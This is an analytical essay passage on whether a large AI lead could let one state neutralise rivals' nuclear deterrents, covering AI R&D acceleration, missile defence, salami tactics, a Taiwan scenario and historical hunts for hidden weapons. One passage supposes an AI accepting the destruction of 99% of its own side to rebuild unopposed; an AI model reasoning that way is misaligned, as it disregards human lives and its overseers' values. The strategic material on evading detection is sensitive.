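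Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder forecast in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He imagines billions of automated scientists compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Its ground campaign lasted 100 hours, and it lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and that if AI progress became explosive, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". He thinks this could hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors would find the submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for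 every missile.

The Gulf War supports the claim about conventional armies much better than the claim about nuclear deterrence. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and it still fired missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in the last week of the war. Aschenbrenner also points to Iran's 2024 attack on Israel with about 300 missiles and drones, of which the defenders stopped about 99%. If those missiles and drones had carried nuclear warheads, the 1% that got through would have caused about three nuclear explosions.

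Aschenbrenner's estimates of the necessary lead depend on how fast technology would advance. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal rate, so a gap of 20 to 30 years would take two or three years to open. Pimpale thinks the United States leads China by roughly seven months. For that lead to produce a 20-year gap, progress would have to be about 34 times faster than normal. Aschenbrenner's claim about months therefore depends mostly on weapons that need little construction. His main example is superhuman hacking that could shut down an opponent's forces before the leader had built much. Such hacking would be a very large advantage against modern conventional armies, but it would be less reliable against nuclear forces that keep their command systems off outside networks.

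*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) places Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks in a "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect AI to automate AI research, so that a small lead grows until rivals can't catch up, and expect the leader to turn that lead into weapons. They also assume the leader can keep its AI under control. A government that doubted this would have good reason not to entrust a nuclear first strike to the system, however capable it was. Pimpale's version of the argument is stronger because it keeps human engineers and officers in charge and doesn't need the lead to grow without limit.

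### Faster AI and slower factories

Pimpale expects AI capable of automating much engineering design to arrive in the mid-2030s if progress continues at about the pace of the past few years. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that his date is too late. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, used internal data from Anthropic, a leading AI company, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

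Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the earlier period in that comparison ran from March 2024 to October 2025. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration. In a separate study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported fast progress in the skills that matter for AI research and found those skills increasingly hard to measure.

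If Pimpale's forecast for 2035 required nine more years at the old pace, doubling the pace would bring the date forward to about 2030 or 2031. METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, which would put the date between 2029 and 2034. Further acceleration would make it earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily narrow the range.

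But METR studied the improvement of AI models, and a disarming strike also needs rockets, satellites and drones. Pimpale himself identifies mass production as the largest technical uncertainty in missile defence. AI should be good at designing a cheap interceptor, but building hundreds of thousands of them to a consistent standard depends on practical knowledge that factory workers and engineers may never have written down. A state can also put them into orbit only as fast as it can launch rockets. Pimpale expects AI to eventually produce ideas faster than researchers can test them in physical experiments. A state that had the necessary AI in 2031 might therefore spend another two to five years building its defences, finishing between 2033 and 2036.

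An article in Small Wars Journal replies that critics raised the same objection about bottlenecks when *Situational Awareness* appeared, and that its timeline has since proved remarkably accurate. This is a good reason to take the early dates for AI seriously, but it is weaker evidence about factories, because the predictions that have come true so far are mostly about software. Aschenbrenner expects robots good enough to build other robots, which would change that, but Pimpale's estimates don't include them.

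Faster progress also affects rivals unevenly. If every leading country doubled its pace, a seven-month lead would still last seven months, but it would represent 14 months of progress at the old rate. A country without access to the best models would fall behind much faster.

### A build-up that rivals can see

A peacetime strike depends on surprise, and Pimpale concedes that nobody could disguise tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. A rival would have several years to watch them go up. It could disperse its mobile launchers, keep more submarines at sea and put its forces on higher alert, so the easy targets in garrisons and ports would disappear. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union responded to American missile defence plans by building many more warheads.

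The most serious problem with the plan is that an attacker would lose surprise by building the defences first, but without them it would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's arsenal. Pimpale replies that the leader could develop answers to each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent new ones. That is plausible for software or sensor design. It is less convincing if the weaker state responds by covering roads or driving launchers out of their garrisons, which takes weeks or months and almost no research. An attacker would also have to coordinate an enormous operation without a leak, and might have to disarm its target's nuclear-armed allies at the same time.

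The dominant power could instead build up its forces openly and never attack. A rival convinced that retaliation would fail might give way without a war. Pimpale thinks a state falling behind should make a deal early, since its bargaining position will worsen every year, and that it might concede natural resources, access to its markets or its claims in space. But the leader has little reason to accept limits on its own forces, because it can expect better terms if it waits.

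A build-up could be dangerous even if it never made a first strike reliable. States that feared losing their weapons would have reason to expand their arsenals, give leaders less time to decide and rely more on launching on warning.

### Weapons that don't arrive by missile

Missile defences cannot stop a weapon already inside the country, a disease or the cutting of a cable. Pimpale recognises that a state facing good missile defences would have a motive to turn to weapons that don't need a missile. He treats Russia's Poseidon torpedo as a minor threat and argues that practical countermeasures exist for fallout and biological weapons, but he gives these threats much less attention than missiles. *Situational Awareness* warns that AI could put new means of mass killing within reach of states such as North Korea, particularly if they stole the best models. This warning is hard to reconcile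 with its claim that the leader would face no contest.

In the earlier example, suppose the dominant power has cut the chance that any missile gets through to 2%, below the 4% needed to deter an attack, but the rival has a separate 10% chance of destroying a city by some other route. The combined chance is then 1 − (0.98 × 0.90), or about 12%. The expected loss is about 295 units against a gain of 100, so the attack is again not worthwhile. Even perfect interceptors would reduce that loss only to 250.

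## The case that the threat survives but protects little

A weaker state that can still destroy a city has good reason to expect that nobody will invade it, but much less reason to expect that it will keep its disputed islands, its allies or its influence abroad. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a 2026 essay, takes this middle position. It shares many of Fearon's doubts about disarming strikes and missile defences, but still predicts that nuclear states without a comparable AI base will "eventually be disempowered".

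The argument assumes that a state's threat to retaliate is more believable when its survival is at stake than when something less important is. If nobody would believe a nuclear threat over a fishing ground, the dominant power can take the fishing ground, and later something else.

### Taking things one at a time

Strategists call this method salami tactics. The Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed in the late 1940s to have beaten his rivals by getting them to cut off parts of their own party like slices of salami. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, defines the term as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence without provoking major retaliation. A fait accompli is a change made without the other side's consent, such as occupying an island, which the other side must then accept or try to reverse.

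If the dominant power demands an island and the weaker state refuses, the dominant power has to start the fight. But if its troops are already on the island, the weaker state has to start it, over something that may not be worth a war. The article cites research by the political scientist Dan Altman, who found that since the First World War states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by coercive threat. Altman's book *Taking Territory* covers 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024. Large conquests have become rarer, according to Dartmouth's Dickey Center, but small seizures have continued. According to slides on the same research from NSI (2018), a state able to deter a brute-force attack may still be unable to deter a fait accompli.

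The method works best when the victim would suffer for retaliating, the change is hard to reverse, the operation takes few resources, the victim doesn't fear further losses, and the first gain opens the way to others. A large lead in AI would help with most of these conditions, but it would make the victim's fear harder to calm, because a state with overwhelming superiority would struggle to convince anyone that it wanted only one island.

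Seizing a territory in slices helps the dominant power only if the weaker state's willingness to retaliate shrinks faster than the size of the prize. Suppose the whole territory is worth 100 units to the dominant power and a city is again worth 5,000. Seizing all of the territory is worthwhile only if the chance of nuclear retaliation is below 2%, and seizing a tenth of it only if the chance is below 0.2%. Willingness to retaliate probably does shrink faster, since a government that would run a 5% risk of nuclear war over a whole province might run almost none over a tenth of one.

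But nobody can predict which slice will be the exception. The essay concedes this, because decisions to escalate depend on leaders' fears for their regime, domestic politics and even personal honour. A leader might put up with a great deal and then react violently to something minor. Suppose an ordinary slice carries a 0.01% risk of retaliation, but there is a one-in-twenty chance that a particular slice is an exception and carries a 10% risk. The overall risk is then about 0.5%, and the expected loss is about 25 units for a gain of 10. A small doubt about what would trigger retaliation can therefore protect things that the weaker state would almost certainly not fight for.

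Delaney similarly argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a state leading the race to build superintelligence could add computing power so gradually that no single step would prompt its rival to act. But unclear limits can also deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever shoot.

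To slice safely, the dominant power would need AI that could predict or manipulate the other side's leaders. According to the essay, superhuman persuasion would probably work very well on an unaided person, but much less well on a leader with trusted AI advisers. A weaker state might have trouble getting such advisers. If its best available models came from the dominant power, their advice might serve that power's interests.

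### Pressure without an attack

The dominant power could also weaken its rival without taking anything. The essay suggests automated "grey zone" attacks, meaning hostile acts short of open war, against a rival's industry and military research. The dominant power could deny each attack, leaving the rival no clear occasion to retaliate. These denials would become less plausible, though, if only one state were capable of the attacks.

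Simply growing faster gives a rival even less to retaliate against. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of world output. Today a large economy and a small one can grow at the same rate for decades, so their relative sizes stay the same. If AI and robots could do nearly all work, an economy could turn its output into more workers, and its growth might speed up as it got bigger. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

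Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is time, and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so the larger economy always grows faster. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%. The formula eventually gives the larger bloc infinite output, so it must fail before then. But 90% of the way to that time, the formula gives the larger bloc about 86% of world output, and at 99%, about 98%.

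The leader must start with more than half of world output, because otherwise other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. Its main doubt is whether the leader could stop other countries from copying its technology, which would take a large, coordinated effort.

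A weaker state can hardly threaten nuclear war over its neighbour's doubling economy, yet that growth would pay for the sensors and interceptors that might later remove its deterrent. The essay also mentions the Soviet Union, which the United States helped to exhaust through an arms race without defeating it in war. That comparison supports a slower and less certain process than the essay suggests, because the Soviet Union lasted for more than four decades of the Cold War and had serious problems of its own making. North Korea's government has survived famine and extreme poverty, which shows that a state can become economically irrelevant without losing control of its territory.

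### Buying time

A wasting asset is a threat that weakens over time because the other side can prepare against it. The essay argues that nuclear deterrence survived partly because past inventions came slowly. In the mid-1950s, the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. If the United States had suddenly acquired a modern intercontinental missile then, it would have been sorely tempted to strike first. Such weapons instead arrived in stages, which gave each side time to protect its forces.

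How long a hidden threat lasts depends on how fast the dominant power improves. In the earlier example of an attack to overthrow a government, the threat stopped deterring once the chance that any weapon survived fell below 4%. If that chance starts at 50%, the threat lasts about 11 years when the chance falls by a fifth every year, and less than four years when it halves every year.

The weaker state's ability to retaliate may not decline steadily. AI can help the hider too, so the Modern War Institute at West Point thinks that leads in the contest between hiding and finding may be short and hard to measure. An expected decline can also protect the weaker state for a while, because a dominant power that thinks an attack will be much safer in five years has a reason to wait rather than risk losing a city now.

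The essay concludes that nuclear weapons mainly buy time, and that the time is worth having only if a state can use it to develop AI and protect its forces. It gives three verdicts on whether a large American lead could undermine nuclear deterrence:

- **China:** probably not. China has its own AI industry, so it could automate its factories, defend its leaders against manipulation and invest in new weapons. Each improvement would make an attack less certain and so buy time for the next.
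- **Russia:** possibly, over the long run. Russia has a large and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its economy and conventional forces would become obsolete unless another country, such as China, supplied it with chips and models.
- **Smaller nuclear states:** much more likely. They have fewer warheads and depend more on other countries, as North Korea depends on China for food and fuel.

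The verdict on small states looks too confident. China has had that leverage over North Korea for decades, and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. Waiting might also help a state with little AI of its own if the technology spreads. RAND describes one view in which rivals invest and imitate until the leader's advantage erodes, and another in which the leader makes its position permanent. Forethought expects the technology to spread a good deal by default, because American AI companies would want to work with foreign factories and workers. But a country under heavy sanctions would get much less of that business, so the states most likely to need time might gain the least from waiting.

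### Tolerance for loss

In the example so far, losing a city always counts as a loss of 5,000 units. A commenter on the essay objected that AI could make a country much less sensitive to damage. Data centres can be spread out and AI systems restored from backups, so an AI might accept the destruction of 99% of its own side if the remaining 1% could rebuild unopposed.

The essay's author agreed that the size of lead a state needs depends on what it values. A state that cares mainly about its position decades later, or can rebuild quickly, can accept more damage now and so needs a smaller lead before it attacks. A state that cares about its living citizens must be nearly certain of escaping retaliation. Delaney similarly distinguishes a decisive advantage from an "overwhelming" one, which lets a state achieve its aims at negligible cost. A government indifferent to casualties doesn't need an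 overwhelming advantage.

In the earlier example, the dominant power expected to lose 250 units by attacking and to gain 100. If its leaders valued a city at 500 units instead of 5,000, the expected loss would be only 25, and they would attack. The weaker state would then need a 40% chance of keeping a usable weapon, rather than 4%, to deter them.

Automated industry might reduce the economic loss from retaliation. Forethought estimates that factories and machines could double about once a year after AI matches human abilities. At that rate, a country that lost 90% of them could replace them in a little over three years, provided that the surviving industry could still make everything it needed. If they doubled only every 30 years or so, as the economy has recently, the same recovery would take about a century, although countries have often rebuilt from war much faster than they first grew.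 Faster rebuilding would not bring back the dead, so it matters most to a government that puts little weight on deaths.

The essay also warns that automation might change what governments value. A state that no longer needs its people as workers or soldiers has less military reason to protect them, and leaders in secure shelters might accept risks that everyone else would bear. The essay presents reckless bargaining as a greater worry than a deliberate nuclear war. For example, two governments might unintentionally cause a catastrophe in a dispute over a share of the Moon's surface because neither feared the consequences enough.

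The author thinks an authoritarian government would have fewer qualms about such sacrifices than a democratic one. That may be true of civilian deaths, but authoritarian rulers still fear losing some things, above all their own lives and their control of the country. For this reason, American nuclear planners in the late Cold War gave more attention to threatening Soviet leaders and armed forces. A weaker state facing a callous opponent would have to threaten what that opponent valued, which might be much harder to reach than a city.

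### The ceiling on coercion

Nuclear states already resist pressure from much richer opponents. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most. He called the record of sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns against nuclear-armed states "extremely mixed", and said even that description was generous.

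These states can raise the risk that a war starts by accident or loss of control, as in Fearon's comparison with an auction, so they don't have to convince anyone that they would calmly choose nuclear war. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance", according to an article in War on the Rocks. In the earlier example of a trade concession worth 10 units, a one-in-a-thousand chance of deliberate retaliation gave the dominant power an expected loss of only 5. If the weaker state could turn the dispute into a crisis with a 1% chance that the dominant power loses a city, the expected loss would be 50, and the demand would no longer be worthwhile.

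Retaliating would also risk the weaker state's own destruction, so it will retaliate only for something it values very highly. This limits how far it can be coerced. The dominant power can press hard on lesser issues, but the risk of retaliation rises steeply as its demands approach the survival of the state or its government. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, accepts that a nuclear state could lose marginal territory below that limit. Recent wars show that even serious attacks can fall below it. *Revisionism reconsidered*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, lists attacks on nuclear-armed states by Iran against Israel, by Ukraine against Russia, and by India, whose 2025 airstrikes hit deep inside Pakistan.

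The ceiling may also be lower for a state with only residual retaliation. Russia can raise the risk of war because many of its weapons would survive an attack. A state with a few hidden weapons might provoke a first strike by putting its forces on alert. If that strike had a 90% chance of destroying all its weapons, the same 1% risk of war would give the dominant power an expected loss of 5 units instead of 50, and it could go ahead with the trade demand. The record of today's nuclear states therefore supports a ceiling, but probably overstates how much it would protect such a state.

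### Pressure over Taiwan, step by step

The essay's example is an American attempt to secure Taiwan's independence from China. This is a hard test of the middle position because, according to the essay, China is the rival most able to protect its deterrent.

The United States might first use AI to build overwhelming conventional forces in the western Pacific. China would still have its nuclear weapons, but it has promised never to use them first, and few people would believe a threat to use them against a build-up. The United States might then run an influence campaign to persuade officials in Beijing that a war over Taiwan would end in a humiliating defeat, while unexplained failures slowed Chinese shipyards. Beijing could respond with sabotage or trade restrictions of its own, but none of the American moves would give it a believable reason for nuclear retaliation.

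Next, the United States might station a few hundred military trainers on the island and gradually build them up into a force of several thousand. To reverse this, China would have to attack American troops, who would thus serve as a tripwire. NSI recommends tripwires as often the best way to deter faits accomplis, but warns that deploying one can itself be a provocation and a fait accompli.

In the last step, Taiwan would formally declare independence and the United States would recognise it. China's 2005 Anti-Secession Law commits the government to use "non-peaceful means" in that event. If the Communist Party's leaders believed that accepting independence would bring them down, the dispute would become one about their survival. They could blockade the island, disperse their missile launchers and send more submarines to sea, each of which would raise the risk of nuclear war. Suppose formal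 independence is worth an additional 20 units to the United States, and the crisis carries a 1% chance of losing an American city. The expected loss is 50 units, so the last step isn't worth taking.

The United States would therefore do best to stop after landing the troops. China would keep its legal claim to Taiwan but lose most of its chance of enforcing it, as the middle position predicts. But Chinese leaders could foresee this too, and might start the crisis when the first trainers arrived, believing it was their last chance to act. Washington could not be sure what they would decide until the trainers had landed.

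## Could AI surveillance find every hidden weapon?

If a weaker state hides N weapons, and the dominant power finds each one independently with probability q, then it finds all of them with probability q^N. The chance that at least one survives is

1 − q^N

If a weaker state has 20 weapons and the dominant power has a 95% chance of finding each, there is a 64% chance that at least one survives. If better sensors raise the chance of finding each weapon to 99%, the chance that any survive falls to 18%. To push it below 4%, the level at which the threat stopped deterring in the earlier example of an overthrown government, the dominant power would need about a 99.8% chance of finding each weapon, which means missing one in 500 instead of one in 20.

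The formula flatters the weaker state, because hidden weapons usually share commanders, codes and guards. A common-mode failure is a single event, such as one defector or one broken code, that exposes many hidden weapons at once. If c is the chance of a failure that exposes all of them, the chance that something survives becomes

(1 − c)(1 − q^N)

| Chance of finding each weapon (q) | Chance of total exposure (c) | Something survives, 20 weapons | Something survives, 100 weapons |
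|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 0% | 18% | 63% |
| 95% | 50% | 32% | 50% |
| 99% | 50% | 9% | 32% |

If the weaker state has 20 weapons, better sensors help the dominant power more than a 50% chance of recruiting an informant who knows where every weapon is, but if it has 100, they help less. Sensors alone would then have to find each weapon with a probability of about 99.3% to match the informant. The weaker state can't solve this problem by building more weapons, because the chance that any survive can never exceed 1 − c, where c is the chance that the dominant power recruits such an informant. A larger arsenal also needs more people who might talk.

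Dividing the arsenal helps more. Suppose two organisations that know nothing of each other each hold 50 weapons, and each has its own 50% chance of exposure. With q at 95%, the chance that at least one weapon survives rises from 50% to 71%.

Past searches give some idea of how large q and c are in practice, and of why searchers fail.

### Iraq's missile launchers, 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. The American-led coalition badly wanted to stop the attacks, because an Israeli counterattack might have driven Arab states out of the coalition. Its planners had good information about Iraq's 28 fixed launchers and estimated that Iraq also had 36 mobile ones, according to *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, a 2001 RAND study by William Rosenau. The Pentagon later thought 36 was probably too low. Iraq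 used only the mobile launchers, which it had dispersed before the bombing began. The fixed sites that aircraft hit on the first night were decoys.

According to *Scud War, Round Two* in Air and Space Forces Magazine, allied aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets. Patrolling pilots saw mobile launchers on 42 occasions but could aim well enough to attack on only eight of them. On radar and infrared, a launcher looked much like any other truck in the desert. Soviet crews typically took as long as 90 minutes to set up and fire a Scud, but Iraqi crews had cut this to under half an hour. When British commandos on the ground found a target, aircraft took at least 50 minutes to bomb it.

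Iraq launched 88 missiles in all. The rate fell from 4.7 a day in the first week to 1.5 a day over the rest of the war. Supporters of the hunt credited it with the decline, but launches rose again in the final week. Rosenau also notes that, after the first week, Iraq fired about as often from the area commandos were searching as from the area they never entered.

Coalition pilots reported hitting about 100 mobile launchers. The US Department of Defense later acknowledged that most, and possibly all, of these were decoys, other vehicles or objects that resembled launchers. After the war, UN inspectors found 62 complete missiles and as many as 19 mobile launchers.

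The main causes were too little usable data and Iraqi deception, and slow reactions made both worse. In 34 of the 42 sightings, the pilots couldn't attack what they had seen. For a first strike, q therefore has to be the chance of finding, recognising and destroying a weapon before it moves, which may be much lower than the chance of seeing it.

### Soviet warheads in Cuba, 1962

American spy planes found the Soviet missile sites in Cuba in October 1962, but American intelligence never found the warheads. The National Security Archive (2013), a research group at George Washington University, used Soviet military documents to show that nuclear warheads were on the island for 59 days. They included 98 for tactical weapons, which are short-range weapons for battlefield use. American analysts mistook nuclear-armed cruise missiles for conventional coastal defences. The CIA's director also underestimated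 Soviet troop numbers. In the State Department's *Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence, February 6*, from 1963, he put the peak at about 22,000, when it was almost 43,000.

The CIA had photographed the main warhead store, at Bejucal, many times. On 16 October it told President Kennedy that Bejucal was the best candidate for a nuclear storage site (National Security Archive, 2008). Analysts then lost interest because the site had only one fence, and turned to another with double fences and guard tents. On 23, 25 and 26 October, low-flying planes photographed at Bejucal the special vans used to carry warheads, but the analysts paid little attention.

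This failure came from poor analysis, since the United States already had the necessary data. The analysts had assumed that the Soviet Union would guard nuclear weapons in Cuba as heavily as it did at home. Skilful hiding doesn't explain the failure, because Soviet officers' own accounts of the operation criticised its camouflage.

The mistake could have been disastrous. An assessment published by the State Department found no positive evidence of warheads but advised assuming that the long-range missiles had them. American planners didn't assume the same about tactical weapons. The National Security Archive concludes that Soviet forces would very probably have used those weapons if American troops had landed. In November, a US warship challenged the freighter carrying some of the warheads home, and Washington apologised to Moscow without suspecting what was on board.

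### Hidden biological programmes

One of Iraq's biological weapons sites escaped bombing in 1991 for much the same reason. The Middle East Policy Council's *New Era Threat* describes the site as a complex of about 24 square kilometres with an ordinary fence and almost no visible security. Coalition aircraft did flatten the chemical weapons plant at Muthanna, which had air defences, gun towers and three perimeter fences.

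Biological weapons programmes are unusually hard to detect from above. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025), explains that the same equipment can serve a weapons laboratory, a drug company or a dairy, and that the buildings have few distinctive external features. UN inspectors exposed Iraq's programme after the Gulf War because they could go inside and question people. In July 1995, Iraq admitted making biological agents, and it disclosed more after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected that August.

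The Soviet Union hid a far larger programme, with 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff. Western governments had suspected a violation of the treaty banning biological weapons since an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned the programme's scale only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. They hadn't known because they lacked access, and the defectors supplied information that satellites could not.

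If each of the 65,000 employees had a one in 10,000 chance of defecting, the chance of at least one defection would be over 99.8%. Yet Soviet leaders began the modern programme in the early 1970s, and it ran for well over a decade before a high-level scientist defected. Smithson describes how the KGB spied constantly on the staff and managers gave scientists access in four stages, telling them at the second that the research was defensive. Few people knew everything that happened even in their own institute.

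This secrecy also limited what each defector could reveal. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that even managers in the civilian part of the programme were not cleared to know about top-level decisions, and that the official documents are still secret. A real common-mode failure may therefore expose only one part of an arsenal, which could leave a state with the single surviving weapon its threat relies on.

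### Tunnels and hostages in Gaza

Gaza is the best recent case of a technologically superior state searching a small area. On 7 October 2023, Hamas and its allies took 251 hostages into a territory about 25 miles long, which Israel had watched closely for years. The Israeli military then controlled the air and had access to communications, AI software that suggested targets, and many ground troops. Over two years, its soldiers rescued eight hostages alive. Negotiated exchanges freed far more, including the last 20 living hostages in October 2025.

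The tunnels beneath Gaza were also longer than Israel had believed. In January 2024, Israeli officials estimated their length at 350 to 450 miles, up from about 250 miles the month before. Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, evaded a top-priority search for a year. A routine patrol killed him in October 2024 without knowing who he was.

Lack of access was again the main cause. Earth and concrete blocked most sensors, and the captors could avoid using phones. But Israel found more hostages than the eight it rescued, because its commanders sometimes held back when an operation might have killed the hostages. A state hunting for nuclear weapons wouldn't have to recover them intact. Israel could also search for two years, while a disarming strike would have to destroy everything within minutes or hours.

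### Soviet submarines

The United States did much better against Soviet missile submarines. Pimpale notes that by the 1980s it could detect and track almost all of them, though not well enough for a disarming strike.

Several things made this easier than hunting for trucks or warheads. The submarines were noisy, and many had to pass through narrow stretches of sea where the US Navy had placed microphones on the seabed. They also went out repeatedly, so the Navy could learn to recognise individual boats. Above all, satellites could count them under construction and in port, so the Navy knew roughly how many there were and could estimate how many it hadn't found. The coalition hunting for Scuds never had a reliable count of the launchers, and American analysts in 1962 didn't know there were any tactical warheads to count.

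Informants can help the hider too. John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, sold secrets to Moscow from the late 1960s until 1985. He may have helped the Soviet Union learn how easily the Americans could hear its submarines, which gave it a reason to build quieter ones.

### What AI would repair

*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, a 2020 report from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, contrasts Cold War reconnaissance with modern "high touch" surveillance. Cold War searchers relied on occasional satellite passes and agent reports. A modern searcher can check the same target repeatedly through drone video, phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and insiders. The report predicts that AI will direct the sensors and combine their results fast enough for a missile to hit the target. It doesn't expect a breakthrough from any single source.

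Combining sensors can make a search much more accurate if their errors are independent. Suppose ten weapons are hidden among 100,000 buildings, and a sensor flags 99% of the buildings that hold a weapon but also 1% of the rest. It would produce about 1,000 false alarms along with the ten real ones, which is too many to attack. If the searcher has three such sensors with independent errors and attacks only buildings flagged by at least two, the false alarms drop to about 30, and the chance of finding all ten weapons is 99.7%.

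This result depends on the sensors' errors being independent. A deep basement might hide a weapon from all three sensors, and a good decoy might fool all three. If each of the ten weapons has a 5% chance of being hidden from all three sensors, the searcher has about a 40% chance of missing at least one, however well the AI analyses the data.

AI should fix much of what went wrong in the Scud hunt. It can distinguish a launcher from a fuel truck more reliably than a pilot looking at a blurred screen, track the launcher between sightings and pass its position to a weapon in seconds. More satellites and drones would provide the data that the coalition lacked. The American search for Iranian launchers and uranium in 2026 is a more recent test of how much such searches have improved.

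It is unclear whether AI would have prevented the analytical failure in Cuba. Software could have noticed that the vans at Bejucal resembled those on the deck of a Soviet freighter that had sailed from a nuclear depot. CIA analysts did not use those vans to link the ship to nuclear weapons until January 1963, but a system that compared every photograph with every other might have done so in October 1962. However, a system trained on pictures of Soviet warhead stores would have learned to look for double fences and repeated the analysts' mistake. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an introduction to a set of essays in the *Texas National Security Review*, warns that models have few nuclear crises to learn from. Developers may have to supplement these with simulations, which will contain their own assumptions about how an enemy behaves.

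AI helps least where the problem is access, but it could still help a lot there. It can read intercepted messages in any language, search stolen files for a single reference, and find patterns over time that no analyst would have the patience to look for. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in journals, and correctly inferred that the United States was working on a bomb. AI could run that kind of check on every scientist, shipment and electricity bill in a country. The Soviet biological programme had 65,000 employees and secretly bought equipment and animals abroad. Today nearly all of those employees would carry phones, and a programme that large would probably be much harder to conceal.

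A small arsenal needs fewer people, but AI might still help the dominant power get the secret from one of them. Suppose 20 people know where all the weapons are, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of defecting or having a device hacked. Over ten years, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is about 63%. If AI doubled the yearly risk to 1%, the chance would rise to 87%. With only five people, the same doubling would raise it from 22% to 39%. The weaker state therefore has a strong reason to share the secret with very few people and to change its arrangements often enough to make old information useless.

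A break-in to one computer would raise c, and this may be the most important effect of AI on hidden weapons. Public debate concentrates on satellites and transparent oceans, which raise q instead.

### How hiders could respond

A weaker state can use decoys, disperse its weapons, keep them underground, avoid electronics or corrupt the data its opponent collects. The Foreign Policy Research Institute expects states to use AI to fake pictures, voices and intercepted messages, and Geist's argument that AI will help deception also applies. But the institute thinks the most likely response is to build more missiles, which raises N in the formula without changing c.

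Hiders also learn from the search. In the late 1960s, American reconnaissance teams entered Laos to find targets on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the route that supplied communist forces in South Vietnam. According to Rosenau, the North Vietnamese worked out the teams' routine. By 1969, patrols that had expected to spend up to six days on the ground were averaging two, and the casualty rate that year reached 50% per mission. Hiders may also need to get very little past the search. By one estimate, 15 trucks a day were enough to supply Hanoi's forces in the South, and the United States couldn't stop them with up to 450 air sorties a day.

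Each of these responses has drawbacks. No country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, and doing so in a crisis might provoke the attack that the missiles were dispersed to survive. Dispersed weapons also need more guards and more local commanders. Avoiding electronics guards against interception but makes it harder to send an order to use the weapons. Iraq's Scud crews dealt with this problem in 1991 by operating on their own after bombing had wrecked the command network. A government might hesitate to let crews with nuclear weapons do the same.

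Switching to simpler technology can even create a new flaw that compromises many devices at once. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, bought pagers because it feared that Israel was tracking its members' phones. Israel had secretly supplied the pagers and hidden explosives in them, and in September 2024 it detonated thousands at once.

AI will probably find most weapons that are large, that move or that depend on many people. These include mobile launchers, although tunnels and decoys could protect some of them. A small weapon that stays still, in a place only a few people know about, gives sensors very little to detect. Finding it would depend on one of those people making a mistake or changing sides.

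### Knowing when the search is over

Searchers can also wrongly conclude that a weapon exists. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that "there can be no doubt that Saddam Hussein has biological weapons". Koblentz (2009) notes in *Living Weapons* that investigations after the invasion showed this claim didn't rest on solid intelligence. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi informant in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted lying. The United States had too little data, because inspectors were absent from Iraq between 1998 and late 2002, and its analysts too readily believed what they had.

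An informant can therefore expose a whole arsenal or invent one. AI might have caught Curveball's lies by comparing his story with travel records and satellite images. But that might not have changed the conclusion, because people who are already convinced can explain away a search that finds nothing.

Suppose a search has a 90% chance of finding a hidden weapon if there is one, and it finds nothing. A leader who had put the chance that the weapon existed at 50% should now put it at about 9%. A leader who began at 90% should still put it at 47%. Both are well above the 4% at which the threat in the earlier example stopped deterring.

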